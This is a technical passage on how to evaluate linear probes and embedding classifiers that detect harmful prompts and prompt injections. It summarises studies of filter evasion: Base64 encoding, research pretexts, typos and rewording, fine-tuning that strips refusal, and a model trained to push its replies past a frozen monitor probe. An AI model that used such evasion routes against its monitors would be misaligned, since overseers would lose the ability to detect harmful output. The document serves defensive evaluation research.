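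The cleanest comparison in the study is between the two versions of *PIShield*. The encoder, the layer, the type of classifier and the token limit are the same, and only the training texts differ. Refitting cut false positives from 48.0% to 1.0% and raised AUROC from 0.744 to 0.9996. Llama's activations therefore already separated these texts, and the released version had the wrong boundary for them. It had mostly learned to flag any text that contains instructions, including 97.6% of the harmless texts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for chatbots. (The 0.9996 is somewhat flattering, because the immediate attacks, half of the malicious test documents, reuse wording from the training data.)

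The refitted classifier did badly on traffic from a working AI agent, where 29.2% of dormant attacks still succeeded, compared with 34.3% without any defence and 7.5% and 8.1% with the fine-tuned encoders. Szczepaniak and colleagues warn that this result is not a fair measure of the method, because they fitted the classifier to activations from texts of at most 256 tokens and then used it on texts of up to 4,096. An otherwise matched comparison can fail in the same way if the maximum text length changes between training and testing.

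### Comparisons that rank whole systems

Many comparisons change several parts at once because they are meant to help choose a system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which continues Anthropic's earlier work on monitors that reuse a model's activations, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a linear probe with two separate classifiers. They fitted the probe to activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They fine-tuned one classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third the size of Haiku 4.5.

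Each detector judged a user's prompt together with the model's reply, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get dangerous weapons information from a model. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against the smaller classifier and slightly more than against the one based on Haiku 4.5.

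A developer needs this kind of ranking to decide what to deploy, but it doesn't show which part of a detector makes it strong or weak. The probe and the Haiku classifier use different underlying models, and training changed only the Haiku classifier's model. The probe also learned from another classifier's graded scores instead of ordinary labels, and it used about a quarter of the training set. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe did about as well with ordinary labels and gained nothing from more data. The choice of model or the training method could still explain the result, because Sonnet 4 may represent these exchanges better than Haiku 4.5 does, or a linear classifier on a frozen model may cope better with unfamiliar attacks.

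They already had most of what they needed to separate these explanations. The graded labels came from a classifier they had fine-tuned from Sonnet 4, and adding it to the comparison would have held the underlying model fixed. Adding a linear probe on Haiku 4.5 would have allowed the same kind of comparison within that model.

Equal refusal rates on WildChat also don't guarantee equal false alarm rates on other text. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, and a filter for weapons information is likely to receive many such requests.

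The ranking is also useful for combining detectors. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each average on the test set, which favours the combinations, though equal weights did almost as well. The probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Again, this lower agreement could come from the different underlying model or from the probe's linear form.

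Two smaller experiments in the paper change one part at a time. In one, the activations stay the same and only the training of the linear probe changes. The full method averages the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and gives more weight to tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. Attacks succeeded most often when Cunningham and colleagues left out both steps, and least often when they used both. So how a linear classifier is trained can change its robustness to a fixed set of attacks, even when the embeddings are identical. In the other experiment, the classifier stays linear and only the choice of layers changes. Every probe that used fewer layers let more attacks through.

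## Telling lost information from a misplaced boundary

In the worked example, perturbation lowered the candidate classifier's score by 31 points and the matched probe's by 26. Both were trained only on clean texts, so these drops don't show whether the embeddings of altered harmful texts are now mixed with those of harmless texts, or are still separate but on the wrong side of the boundary that both classifiers learned. A refit probe, which is a linear probe trained on embeddings of altered texts, can often show which is the case.

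### Training a probe on altered texts

The developer keeps the encoder frozen, perturbs a set of harmful and harmless texts, embeds them, and fits a logistic regression probe to the embeddings. The developer then picks the threshold that flags 1% of perturbed harmless validation texts. The harmless texts need the same perturbations as the harmful ones, because if only the harmful training texts contained typos, the probe could do well just by detecting typos.

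The probe must again be tested on texts it was not trained on. On 384-dimensional embeddings, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 385 texts. A perfect score on a few hundred training texts is therefore not evidence that the classes are separable.

A further test uses a kind of perturbation left out of training. Suppose the refit probe is trained on typos and synonym swaps. It catches 82% of new texts altered in those ways but only 66% of reworded texts, compared with 64% for the matched probe. Retraining has then improved detection of the alterations it covered but barely helped with rewording. Rewording may mix the classes, or it may just move the embeddings in a different direction. To find out which, the developer would refit a probe on reworded texts.

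The idea has a precedent in work on images. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked why image classifiers do badly on domains missing from their training data, such as images in a different style. They trained a network on several domains, froze all but its last, linear layer, and refitted that layer with images from the missing domain included. On other images from that domain, the refitted network beat the best existing methods by roughly 10–15% and usually came close to a network whose layers were all trained with the same extra images. So the frozen features were mostly good enough, and the poor performance came from the last layer.

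Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried the refit on features from before the network had trained on the task, but it did not work reliably. A long feature vector alone therefore doesn't explain why the refit succeeded after training.

Nobody had chosen those images to fool the network, so the result makes a misplaced boundary a plausible explanation for the failures of attacked text filters, but doesn't establish it. There is also theoretical evidence that the features can be the bottleneck instead. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) analyses a small two-layer network and finds that if ordinary training learns a useful feature poorly, a later training method designed for unfamiliar data can hardly learn it either.

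If the refit probe succeeds with few false alarms, the embeddings still separate the classes under those perturbations. A failure is harder to interpret, because the classes might need a curved boundary or the probe may have had too few altered texts to learn from. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe their linear refit as a lower bound on what the features allow, and the same holds for text. The developer should next refit a random forest or a small neural network on more altered texts. If those also fail, lost information becomes the most likely explanation, though repeated failures can't prove that the classes overlap too much for any classifier to separate them.

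### Splitting the 31 points

Suppose the refit probe catches 82% of the perturbed harmful texts in the worked example. There are now five scores, and the candidate's drop can be written as a chain of differences between them:

92 − 61 = (92 − 90) + (90 − 82) + (82 − 64) + (64 − 61) = 2 + 8 + 18 + 3

| Difference | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate on clean text, minus matched probe on clean text | 2 | The candidate's clean lead |
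| Matched probe on clean text, minus refit probe on perturbed text | 8 | Loss that refitting did not recover |
| Refit probe on perturbed text, minus matched probe on perturbed text | 18 | Loss from a misplaced boundary |
| Matched probe on perturbed text, minus candidate on perturbed text | 3 | The candidate's shortfall under attack |

The first and last rows add up to the excess drop of 5, and the middle rows add up to the matched probe's own drop of 26. Most of that 26 now looks repairable without a new encoder.

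This sum telescopes because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the total is 31 regardless of the refit probe's score. If that score were 50%, the split would be 2 + 40 − 14 + 3, which also equals 31. The matching total therefore doesn't show that the split is right, and the negative term would suggest that the refit had gone wrong.

The split doesn't prove what caused each part. The 8 points, for example, may not be information the encoder lost. If 8 of every 100 altered texts are no longer harmful, a probe that catches 90% of the remaining 92 will catch about 83, which would explain nearly the whole gap. A small training set could also explain it. A developer who trained the matched probe on 20,000 clean texts and the refit probe on 1,000 altered ones should train one more probe on 1,000 clean texts and test it on clean text. If that probe scores 84% instead of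 90%, most of the 8 points could come from the amount of data.

The figures also depend on which classifier is refitted as the control. If a refitted neural network caught 87%, using it instead of the linear refit would change the middle terms from 8 and 18 to 3 and 23.

The 18 points also do not predict how much the candidate would gain from retraining. The refit probe only has to handle perturbed texts, while a deployed filter has to handle clean ones as well, and one boundary may not suit both. In the typo study by David and colleagues, retraining on altered texts did not lower the score on clean texts, but a developer should still check the refit probe on clean texts, especially for false alarms.

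### Moving only the threshold

A refit changes both the probe's weights and its threshold, while threshold recalibration, a separate control, changes only the threshold. If resetting the matched probe's threshold on perturbed harmless texts raised its catch rate from 64% to 71%, then 7 of the 18 points would be due to the threshold and could be recovered without retraining. The other 11 would be due to the direction of the boundary.

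*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives a clear example of a boundary that is wrong only in its position. In it, a language model was trained to lower the score that a frozen linear probe gave its replies. Within the first five training steps, the embeddings of harmful and harmless replies moved together towards the probe's safe side. The two groups stayed apart, but the harmful one had crossed the old boundary.

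Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on a larger scale in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They trained linear probes on the last-token activations of each of six chat models, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples, after which it almost entirely stopped refusing harmful requests. Finally, they applied the unchanged probes to the same prompts in the damaged models. Six models, four layers and three training runs gave 72 measurements.

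The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995. Their accuracy at the old threshold ranged from 50% (the level expected from guessing) to 95%, and was at most 60% in 49 of the 72 cases. Accuracy tended to be lower when the average score had moved further (rank correlation −0.80). A developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the probes had lost the information, while checking only AUROC would have hidden the misplaced threshold in most of them.

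Lee and colleagues then recalibrated the threshold using only harmless prompts, setting it so that 5% of 100 scored above it. Across four of the models, accuracy on the remaining prompts ranged from 45% to 97%, where calling every prompt harmless would score 33%. For OLMo-2-7B, accuracy was 96–97% at the shallowest layer tested but only 63–70% at the deepest. For Llama-3.1-8B, recalibration helped in eight of twelve cases and hurt in four.

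These probes had been trained on the same prompts used to test them, which inflates the results. In a stricter check on Llama-3.1-8B, with separate prompts for training, calibration and testing, AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942. Recalibration raised balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of harmful and harmless prompts classified correctly) from 60% to 71%. The threshold was therefore part of the problem, but the gain was modest, and the ranking of the prompts had probably worsened too.

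In this study the model changed while the prompts stayed the same. Changing the model moves the embeddings of all texts, so a sample of harmless prompts shows how far the scores have shifted and can be used to recalibrate the threshold. An attacker who rewords a harmful request moves only that request's embedding. For typos, it still makes sense to recalibrate on harmless texts with typos, because ordinary users make them too. But if harmless users rarely write in the altered form, the false alarms that count are those on clean text. The threshold is then already as low as the 1% limit allows, so it can't be lowered to gain the 7 points in the example.

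Not all studies find that the classes survive fine-tuning. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that three guard models (language models trained to judge whether text is safe) lost their protection after fine-tuning on harmless data. The worst case was Granite Guardian, whose refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%. CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, also fell to zero, and the paper concludes that fine-tuning destroyed the boundary between harmful and harmless texts inside the model. This may be right, but low similarity to the old representation does not show that the classes now overlap. A probe refitted on the new activations would test this more directly.

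### Decoding the text before the encoder

A developer can also change the text without changing the encoder or the classifier. Ahmed and colleagues built a Base64 decoder that does this. It raised the catch rate from 7% to 100%, and the average score of the encoded harmful prompts from 0.09 to 0.63.

The comparison doesn't show whether the encoder or the classifier failed on the undecoded prompts. Their average score of 0.09 doesn't help much, because a few high scores could account for it. If the seven prompts that the filter caught scored 0.9 each, the other 93 would average only about 0.03. The highest score reported for a harmless prompt is 0.027, so a lower threshold might not catch many more of the undecoded prompts without also flagging harmless ones. Refitting a probe on harmful and harmless undecoded prompts would distinguish an encoder failure from a classifier failure.

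The test of the decoder itself also leaves out encoded harmless prompts. The filter adds the word "DECODED" to whatever it decodes, and a classifier might flag a prompt because of that marker or the odd formatting around it. A filter that flagged every encoded prompt would also catch 100% of the harmful ones. Encoding some harmless prompts, decoding them and counting the false alarms would test for this.

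The filter did much worse on the 60 harmful requests with a research or teaching pretext, and caught them all only at the lower threshold of 0.03. The printed range of their scores contradicts this result, but the range seems to be the mistake. Recall was 75% at a threshold of 0.04, 58% at 0.05, 33% at 0.06 and zero at 0.07, so the scores must have been spread between 0.03 and 0.07, which fits the reported average of 0.05.

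If so, the low threshold does catch these prompts, but it may also flag harmless ones. The reported absence of false alarms at 0.03 is doubtful, because the classifier's precision and recall imply a false alarm rate of about 6% at 0.25, and lowering the threshold cannot reduce that rate. The harmless prompts were also ordinary instructions that had not been restructured in the same way. A teacher's real question about poisons might well score between 0.03 and 0.07 too. Until someone tests harmless requests with the same pretext, we won't know whether a lower threshold separates harmful prompts from harmless ones or only prompts with a pretext from prompts without one.

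### Noise added directly to the embeddings

A developer can alter the vectors instead of the texts. Sahoo and colleagues did this to imitate a company updating its language model but keeping the old classifier. They trained a logistic regression on embeddings of toxic and non-toxic online comments, then perturbed the test embeddings and rescaled them to length 1. They report that the classifier's performance fell to chance at a perturbation strength of σ = 0.02, supposedly a rotation of about 1°.

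Their appendix defines three kinds of disturbance, and σ has a different meaning in each:

| Disturbance | What happens to each embedding | Rotation at σ = 0.02 | Rotation at σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Every coordinate gets its own random number with spread σ | about 31° | about 77° |
| Directional | All embeddings get the same vector of length σ | about 1.1° | about 8.5° |
| Subspace | A random rotation applies to all embeddings, at an angle of σ × 90° | 1.8° | 13.5° |

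The angles follow from the formulas. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60. The noise is nearly at right angles to an embedding of length 1, so it turns the embedding by about arctan(0.60), or 31°.

Sahoo and colleagues do not state which disturbance produced the headline fall. They describe a disturbance of 1°, which fits only the directional version, but they explain the collapse with the Gaussian formula, in which all 896 coordinates add to the noise. If the headline result came from Gaussian noise, the embeddings turned about thirty times as far as the abstract suggests.

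Even 31° of random noise doesn't easily explain a fall to chance. Sahoo and colleagues report that noise below σ = 0.01 lowered AUROC by less than 5%. If the scores within each class follow a bell curve of the same width, then

AUROC = Φ(1.04 / √(1 + r²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the spread that the noise adds to the scores, divided by the spread they already had. Without noise this gives 0.85. An AUROC of 0.80 at σ = 0.01 would need an r² of about 0.52. Doubling σ quadruples r² to 2.06, and AUROC falls to about 0.72, well above the reported 0.50.

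The three kinds of disturbance also ended within about six points of each other at full strength, although their rotations differ by up to a factor of nine. Neither the directional shift nor the common rotation should have mixed the classes. An error common to all the tests might explain these results, perhaps in how the classifier received the disturbed vectors. Scoring yes/no verdicts instead of graded scores could also explain them, but the appendix defines AUROC with graded probabilities.

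A refit probe would have been especially useful here. It should recover nearly all the lost performance after a directional shift or a common rotation, but only part of it after Gaussian noise, which differs from text to text. Sahoo and colleagues advise developers to retrain the classifier at every model update, which assumes that a refit would succeed.

Measurements on real updates show much less degradation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained linear probes to detect unsafe prompts in four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a distilled model (one fine-tuned on text written by a stronger model). Distillation rotated the activations of individual prompts by roughly 16° to 38° (cosines of 0.96 to 0.79), about as far as the Gaussian noise at σ = 0.02, but the probes' AUROC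 changed by only −0.011 to +0.010. AUROC also changed little on the chat models, and on a separate set of 2,474 prompts the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

Tsatsos also found that the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, and that the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. Activations can rotate this far without changing how the probe ranks prompts if most of the movement is at right angles to the probe's weight vector. These results don't show whether the old thresholds still worked, and the probes that Lee and colleagues tested are a reason to check.

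So a rotation of 1° or 31° means little until a developer compares it with the effects of real alterations. In the study by David and colleagues, a typo turned the last-token vector by 4.7°, which corresponds to a displacement of 0.082 for embeddings of length 1. If the cosine between that displacement and the probe's weight vector is −0.5, the embedding moves 0.041 towards the harmless side. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.02 turns the embedding by 31°, but typically moves it only 0.02 along the weight vector, and as often away from the boundary as towards it. The typo would then do more damage than the noise, with less than a sixth of the rotation.

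A developer using noise should therefore first embed a few hundred texts and their altered versions, and record how far each alteration moves the embedding, both in total and along the probe's weight vector. Noise that matches only the total movement will usually move embeddings too little along the weight vector. It is simpler to add the recorded movements themselves to the embeddings of other texts, though some of the resulting vectors may not correspond to any real text.

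## Checking that the probe reads harm and not surface features

Neither a matched probe nor a refit probe shows what a classifier uses to distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones. Suppose a developer takes the harmful training prompts from a collection of short commands and the harmless ones from a collection of emails. The candidate classifier and the matched probe can then both score above 90% by distinguishing commands from emails. If a perturbation rewrites the commands as chatty messages, both classifiers fail. The developer may then replace the encoder even though it still represents harm, in a direction that neither classifier learned because separating the training prompts didn't require it.

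### Baselines that never see the embedding

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same split as the probe, but using only word counts, short character sequences or text length as input. If it does as well as the probe, the test gives no evidence that the probe uses more than surface features.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *False Sense of Security* on the usual kind of safety data, one harmful dataset paired with one harmless dataset. A support vector machine (SVM) trained on a language model's last-token activations was more than 98% accurate on every pair. A naive Bayes classifier that only counted single words or pairs of words scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Accuracy was still 94% to 98% using activations from after the first layer, where the model has done little processing.

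If a classifier that uses only word counts scores near 100% on a test, a probe's high score on the same test can't show that the probe detects harm. It doesn't show that the probe relies on word counts either, because two classifiers can both score near 100% using different evidence. Comparing the two classifiers is more informative on prompts whose words don't predict the label.

Tsatsos used such a set, XSTest, in his study of probe transfer. Its 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts share alarming words, so that a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) has a counterpart about killing a person. He tested only on types of prompt that were missing from training. A logistic regression on sequences of three to five characters reached an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.679 for single words and 0.508 for length alone. The probes on four base models reached 0.878 to 0.931,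 so they clearly used something that simple text statistics miss.

Much of that advantage disappeared on prompts from OR-Bench, another public benchmark, where the character classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. A developer should therefore run the text-only baseline on more than one test set.

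The baseline can leave out the words of the text. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that detect prompt injections in the emails, files and web pages that AI agents read. They fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers, four describing position in the conversation and three describing text length. In the standard test it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the 0.97 to 1.00 of probes on the model's activations. The injections arrived at predictable moments and made the text longer, so a classifier could find most of them from position and length alone.

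The developer should also test the baseline on the perturbed texts. In the worked example, the matched probe caught 90% of clean harmful texts and 64% of perturbed ones. If a character classifier caught 88% and 61%, the two drops would be nearly equal (26 and 27 points), and the probe might be relying on little more than spelling. The developer should then change the training data before concluding that the encoder is at fault. If the character classifier caught only 40% of the clean texts, the probe would have to be using something other than spelling, and its drop would be better evidence about the embeddings.

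### When the perturbation gives away the label

Harmless texts need the same perturbations as harmful ones, both in a test and when a developer refits a probe. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) showed why in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, using Base64 and two simple letter-substitution ciphers. They computed a harmfulness score from a model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each token. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, the score's AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89, which looks fairly robust.

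A statistic based on character entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses its characters, did better without any language model. It reached 0.997 to 1.000 on the same comparison by detecting the encoding, but only 0.513 on unencoded prompts. When Luo and colleagues also encoded the harmless prompts, the harmfulness score fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, and four other models gave similar results.

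(Ordinary character entropy can't change under a cipher that swaps letters one for one. Either the statistic includes something more, such as normal letter frequencies, or the near-perfect figures come from Base64 alone. The result with both classes encoded doesn't depend on this.)

A classifier that saw only text length scored 0.49 to 0.62 across the tests, so a developer who checked only length would have missed the problem. The fall to 0.50 doesn't prove that the model's internal signals lost all information about harm, because the classifier that produced that score was trained on unencoded text.

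### Harmless twins

Matched negatives are harmless texts that are identical to a harmful text except for the harmful part. A classifier that has learned the format instead of the harm will flag both texts.

Wang and colleagues made such twins by asking GPT-4o to swap the dangerous words for innocent ones, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Their probes labelled only 8% to 37% of the twins correctly. Since the twins are harmless, the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of them. (One passage in the paper implies the opposite scoring, but the rest of its argument only works if calling a twin harmless counts as correct.)

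They then repeated the test with different classifiers on the same activations from Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model. The SVM, a logistic regression and a neural network with 100 hidden units all scored 99.0% on ordinary test data and about 23% to 30% on the twins. After GPT-4o paraphrased the twins to remove the typical phrasing of harmful requests, the network scored 90.2% and the SVM 82.7%. The paraphrased twins are still harmless, so the higher scores mean fewer false alarms and don't show that either classifier can catch a reworded harmful request.

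Wang and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the agreement between classifiers that superficial learning is inherent to probing. All three classifiers had the same training data, which contained no harmless text in the style of a harmful request, so training did not require them to distinguish a request about a bomb from a similarly worded one about bread. The activations may still contain that difference. The paper's plots show the activations for harmful prompts and their harmless twins in the same cluster, but a two-dimensional plot could miss a difference along other dimensions. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models were 96.5% to 100% accurate, but the reported figures are for the original datasets, not the twins. Training a probe on harmful prompts and their twins, then testing it on new pairs, would settle whether the activations contain the difference.

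Kale and Vishwanath did a version of this experiment for prompt injection in AgentDojo, a test environment that simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel agency. For each attack they made a clean twin, which was the same moment in the same task without the planted text, and a look-alike, which kept the attack's formatted block but put a harmless notice inside it. Both are necessary because the clean twin lacks the entire block, so a classifier could separate it from the attack by the formatting alone.

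The table gives the median share of texts flagged across six open models, at the default threshold of 0.5. In each pair, the first figure is for applications the classifier saw in training and the second is for new ones.

| Test case | Standard probe | Logistic regression, standard data | Logistic regression, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin (harmless) | 80% / 70% | 59% / 39% | 17% / 6% |
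| Look-alike (harmless) | 98% / 94% | 95% / 81% | 11% / 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% / 82% | 81% / 58% | 33% / 15% |
| Attack as plain text | 98% / 95% | 97% / 89% | 96% / 58% |

All three are linear classifiers on the same models' activations. Changing the fitting method reduced false alarms on clean twins in familiar applications from 80% to 59%, and adding matched negatives to the training data reduced them further to 17%. So the activations did separate most attacks from their twins, but classifiers trained on the standard data had learned the wrong boundary. False alarms also fell on the harmless instructions in the third row, which none of the classifiers were trained on.

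Adding harmless examples reduced false alarms more when they came from the same moments as the attacks. In a test that kept the layer fixed, adding these "twins" cut the false-alarm rate on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean examples from other moments cut it only to 45%. Adding twins without look-alikes left 89% of look-alikes flagged, and adding only look-alikes left 37% of twins flagged. With both added, the rates were 16% for twins and 9% for look-alikes.

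Training on matched negatives also lowered the share of plain-text attacks caught in new applications, from 89% to 58%. Part of this drop came from the threshold, since scores were lower overall in new applications. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of a new application's normal traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 74% for the one trained on matched negatives. Most clean twins score below such a strict threshold, so they aren't flagged even though the standard probe still relies on the shortcut.

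A probe that separates attacks from their twins may still be relying only on surface text. A word-based filter trained on the same matched data separated them at least as well as the probe did. AgentDojo reuses the same attacker accounts within each application, so a classifier can partly rely on a bank account number or email address it saw in training. The new applications share none of these strings, and the probe still ranked attacks above their twins there, with an AUROC of 0.92.

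To extend the twin test to robustness, a developer can apply the same perturbation to a harmful text and its twin and count how often the harmful text still scores higher. Suppose the matched probe ranks 95 of 100 pairs correctly on clean text and 91 after perturbation, while its catch rate falls from 90% to 64%. The embeddings then still distinguish the harmful part, and much of the drop in catch rate probably comes from a shift shared by both texts in a pair. If the count instead falls to about 50, the probe no longer distinguishes harmful texts from their twins, and the next step is to refit it on perturbed pairs.

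### Holding out whole datasets

Twins only control for features the developer has thought of. Holding out a whole dataset also exposes shortcuts nobody has thought of, because the probe can't learn the cues that identify that dataset during training.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained a logistic regression on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B. With the usual random split, AUROC was 0.996. When each dataset was tested with a classifier trained on the other 17, the pooled AUROC was 0.912. Across four models, the gap between the two AUROCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

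After he merged two similar datasets, 17 remained. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising any of those eleven datasets is enough to know the label. A classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 89% of the time on raw activations and 96.6% of the time on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features meant to be easier to interpret.

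But single-class datasets can't fully explain the gap, because the weighted gap was larger, at 12.5 points, on the five datasets with a real mix of both classes. Fomin also tried adversarial training, sample reweighting, class balancing and removing the directions that identify datasets, and none closed the gap. Removing those directions can also damage the ones that identify attacks, because the two sets partly overlap.

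To find individual shortcuts, he compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, wⱼ, with its weight when dataset i is missing, wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾:

retention of feature j = the smallest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i

Suppose a feature's weight is 0.8 with all the datasets included and falls no lower than 0.7 when any one of them is left out. Its retention is at least 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88, and it probably reflects something that attacks have in common. If leaving out one dataset instead cuts the weight to 0.1, its retention is 0.125 and it depended on that dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts.

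Shortcuts explain only part of the gap. A dataset left out of training may contain the only examples of some type of attack, so the classifier also has less to learn from. The pooled AUROC combines scores from several classifiers, one for each left-out dataset. If the classifiers' score scales differ, the pooled AUROC can fall even when each classifier ranks its own test prompts well. Pooling is hard to avoid because datasets with only one class have no AUROC of their own. Results for each dataset are still worth reporting, because an overall score can hide a failure on one source, as it did with the fine-tuned encoders that flagged harmless Wikipedia texts.

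Performance fell much further in Wang and colleagues' study. Their probes, trained on one harmless and one harmful dataset, caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful datasets. Probes trained on a single pair of datasets are especially likely to rely on cues specific to those datasets. But these catch rates were measured at a fixed threshold, so they don't show whether the probes had stopped ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones or only needed a new threshold.

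For a matched-probe test, the developer should hold the same dataset out of training for both classifiers and compare their scores on its unperturbed and perturbed texts. If both classifiers still catch most of the unperturbed harmful texts but miss the perturbed ones, dataset cues are less likely to explain their shared failure.

### Random labels and what they can measure

A flexible classifier can also do well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that label words, for example as nouns or verbs. In a control task, every distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. They then define

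selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 70% on the control has a selectivity of 27 points. If it scored 92% on the control, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and the 97% would be weaker evidence about what the embeddings encode. In "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), linear probes had higher selectivity than neural networks at similar accuracy, which is another reason to prefer a linear control.

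The method doesn't carry over directly to safety filters because whole prompts, unlike words, should not recur between training and test data. If each prompt gets its own random label, no classifier can predict the labels of new prompts, and all of them score about 50%. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes a similar argument for its own experiments, in which a linear probe was tested only on words absent from training.

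A developer can restore the original idea by giving the random labels to something that does recur, such as the source dataset. Suppose the data come from twelve datasets, and the developer picks six at random and labels all their prompts "harmful". If the probe correctly predicts these labels for 95% of new prompts and the real labels for 97%, its selectivity is 2 points. Its success on the real task could come almost entirely from recognising datasets. Judging by Fomin's dataset classifier, control scores this high seem realistic.

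A probe can have high selectivity even if it has learned vocabulary instead of harm. If harmful prompts contain telltale words in both the training and the test data, a probe that relies on those words will do well on the real task and badly on random labels for individual prompts, which gives it high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property, but that inference is too strong for harmfulness. Random labels can expose memorisation, but twins or a text-only baseline are still needed to check whether the probe relies on surface features.

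Researchers also disagree about what a control score measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially. The score depends on the representation as well as the probe, so a developer should compare selectivity between classifiers that use the same embeddings, not between encoders. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions whether a probe should lose credit for memorising. A deployed filter may benefit from remembering known attacks, but that would be weak evidence of how it handles new ones.

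### Scoring the same questions without the rewording

A perturbation test can also mislead if the texts differ in more than the perturbation. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, an example from research on honesty, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned pairs of models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible incorrect ones, and trained linear probes to tell their activations apart. For each of five models, the best layer's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. On paraphrases of 106 held-out questions, AUROC was 0.52 to 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the probes depend heavily on how a question is phrased.

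But the paraphrases were of questions that weren't used in training, and the paper doesn't report a score for those 106 questions in their original wording. So the whole drop in score could in principle come from the new questions rather than the paraphrasing.

Other results in the paper make this unlikely. When Zolfaghari kept each question entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, AUROC fell by at most 0.0192. Probes trained on TruthfulQA also scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions on academic subjects.

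The same results count against wording as the cause. MMLU questions surely differ more from TruthfulQA questions than a paraphrase does from its original. The strength of the paraphrase also made almost no difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.587 with substituted words, 0.593 with restructured sentences and 0.579 after translation into another language and back. If wording were the cause, the mildest change would probably have lowered AUROC the least.

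The paraphrase tests may all share a problem, and Zolfaghari lists one possible cause among her limitations. She had lost the original computing environment, so the fine-tuned weights in these tests may have come from different settings than those in the main experiment. A probe fitted to one pair of models could fail on another pair even if every question stayed the same. This is plausible because each fine-tuning run evidently changes a model in its own, easily detectable way. In her control, a probe could tell apart two models fine-tuned on random, unrelated subsets of data with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00.

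Scoring the 106 original questions with the same probes and fine-tuned models would show whether the paraphrasing lowered AUROC. If AUROC is near 1 on the originals, the paraphrasing caused the drop. If it is about 0.55, the probes were already failing on the original questions.

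## Measuring the difference and reporting it

In the worked example, the candidate classifier lost 31 points under perturbation and the matched probe lost 26. The 5-point difference may be due to chance, depending on how many texts the developer tested and how often the two classifiers missed the same ones.

### Computing the excess text by text

Both classifiers score the same texts, so the developer can compute an excess for each harmful text and then take the average. Write 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss. For text i,

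eᵢ = (candidate on clean − candidate on perturbed) − (probe on clean − probe on perturbed)

For text i, eᵢ is 1 if the perturbation gets the text past only the candidate, −1 if it gets the text past only the probe, and 0 if it gets the text past both or neither. The mean of these values is the excess drop. Its standard error is s/√n, where s is their standard deviation and n is the number of texts.

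Suppose that out of every 100 harmful texts, the perturbation gets 16 past both classifiers, 15 past the candidate alone and 10 past the probe alone. The drop is then 31 points for the candidate and 26 for the probe, a mean difference of 5 points, and s is about 0.5. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean difference, so it runs from 0.6 to 9.4 points with 500 harmful texts and from 2.8 to 7.2 with 2,000.

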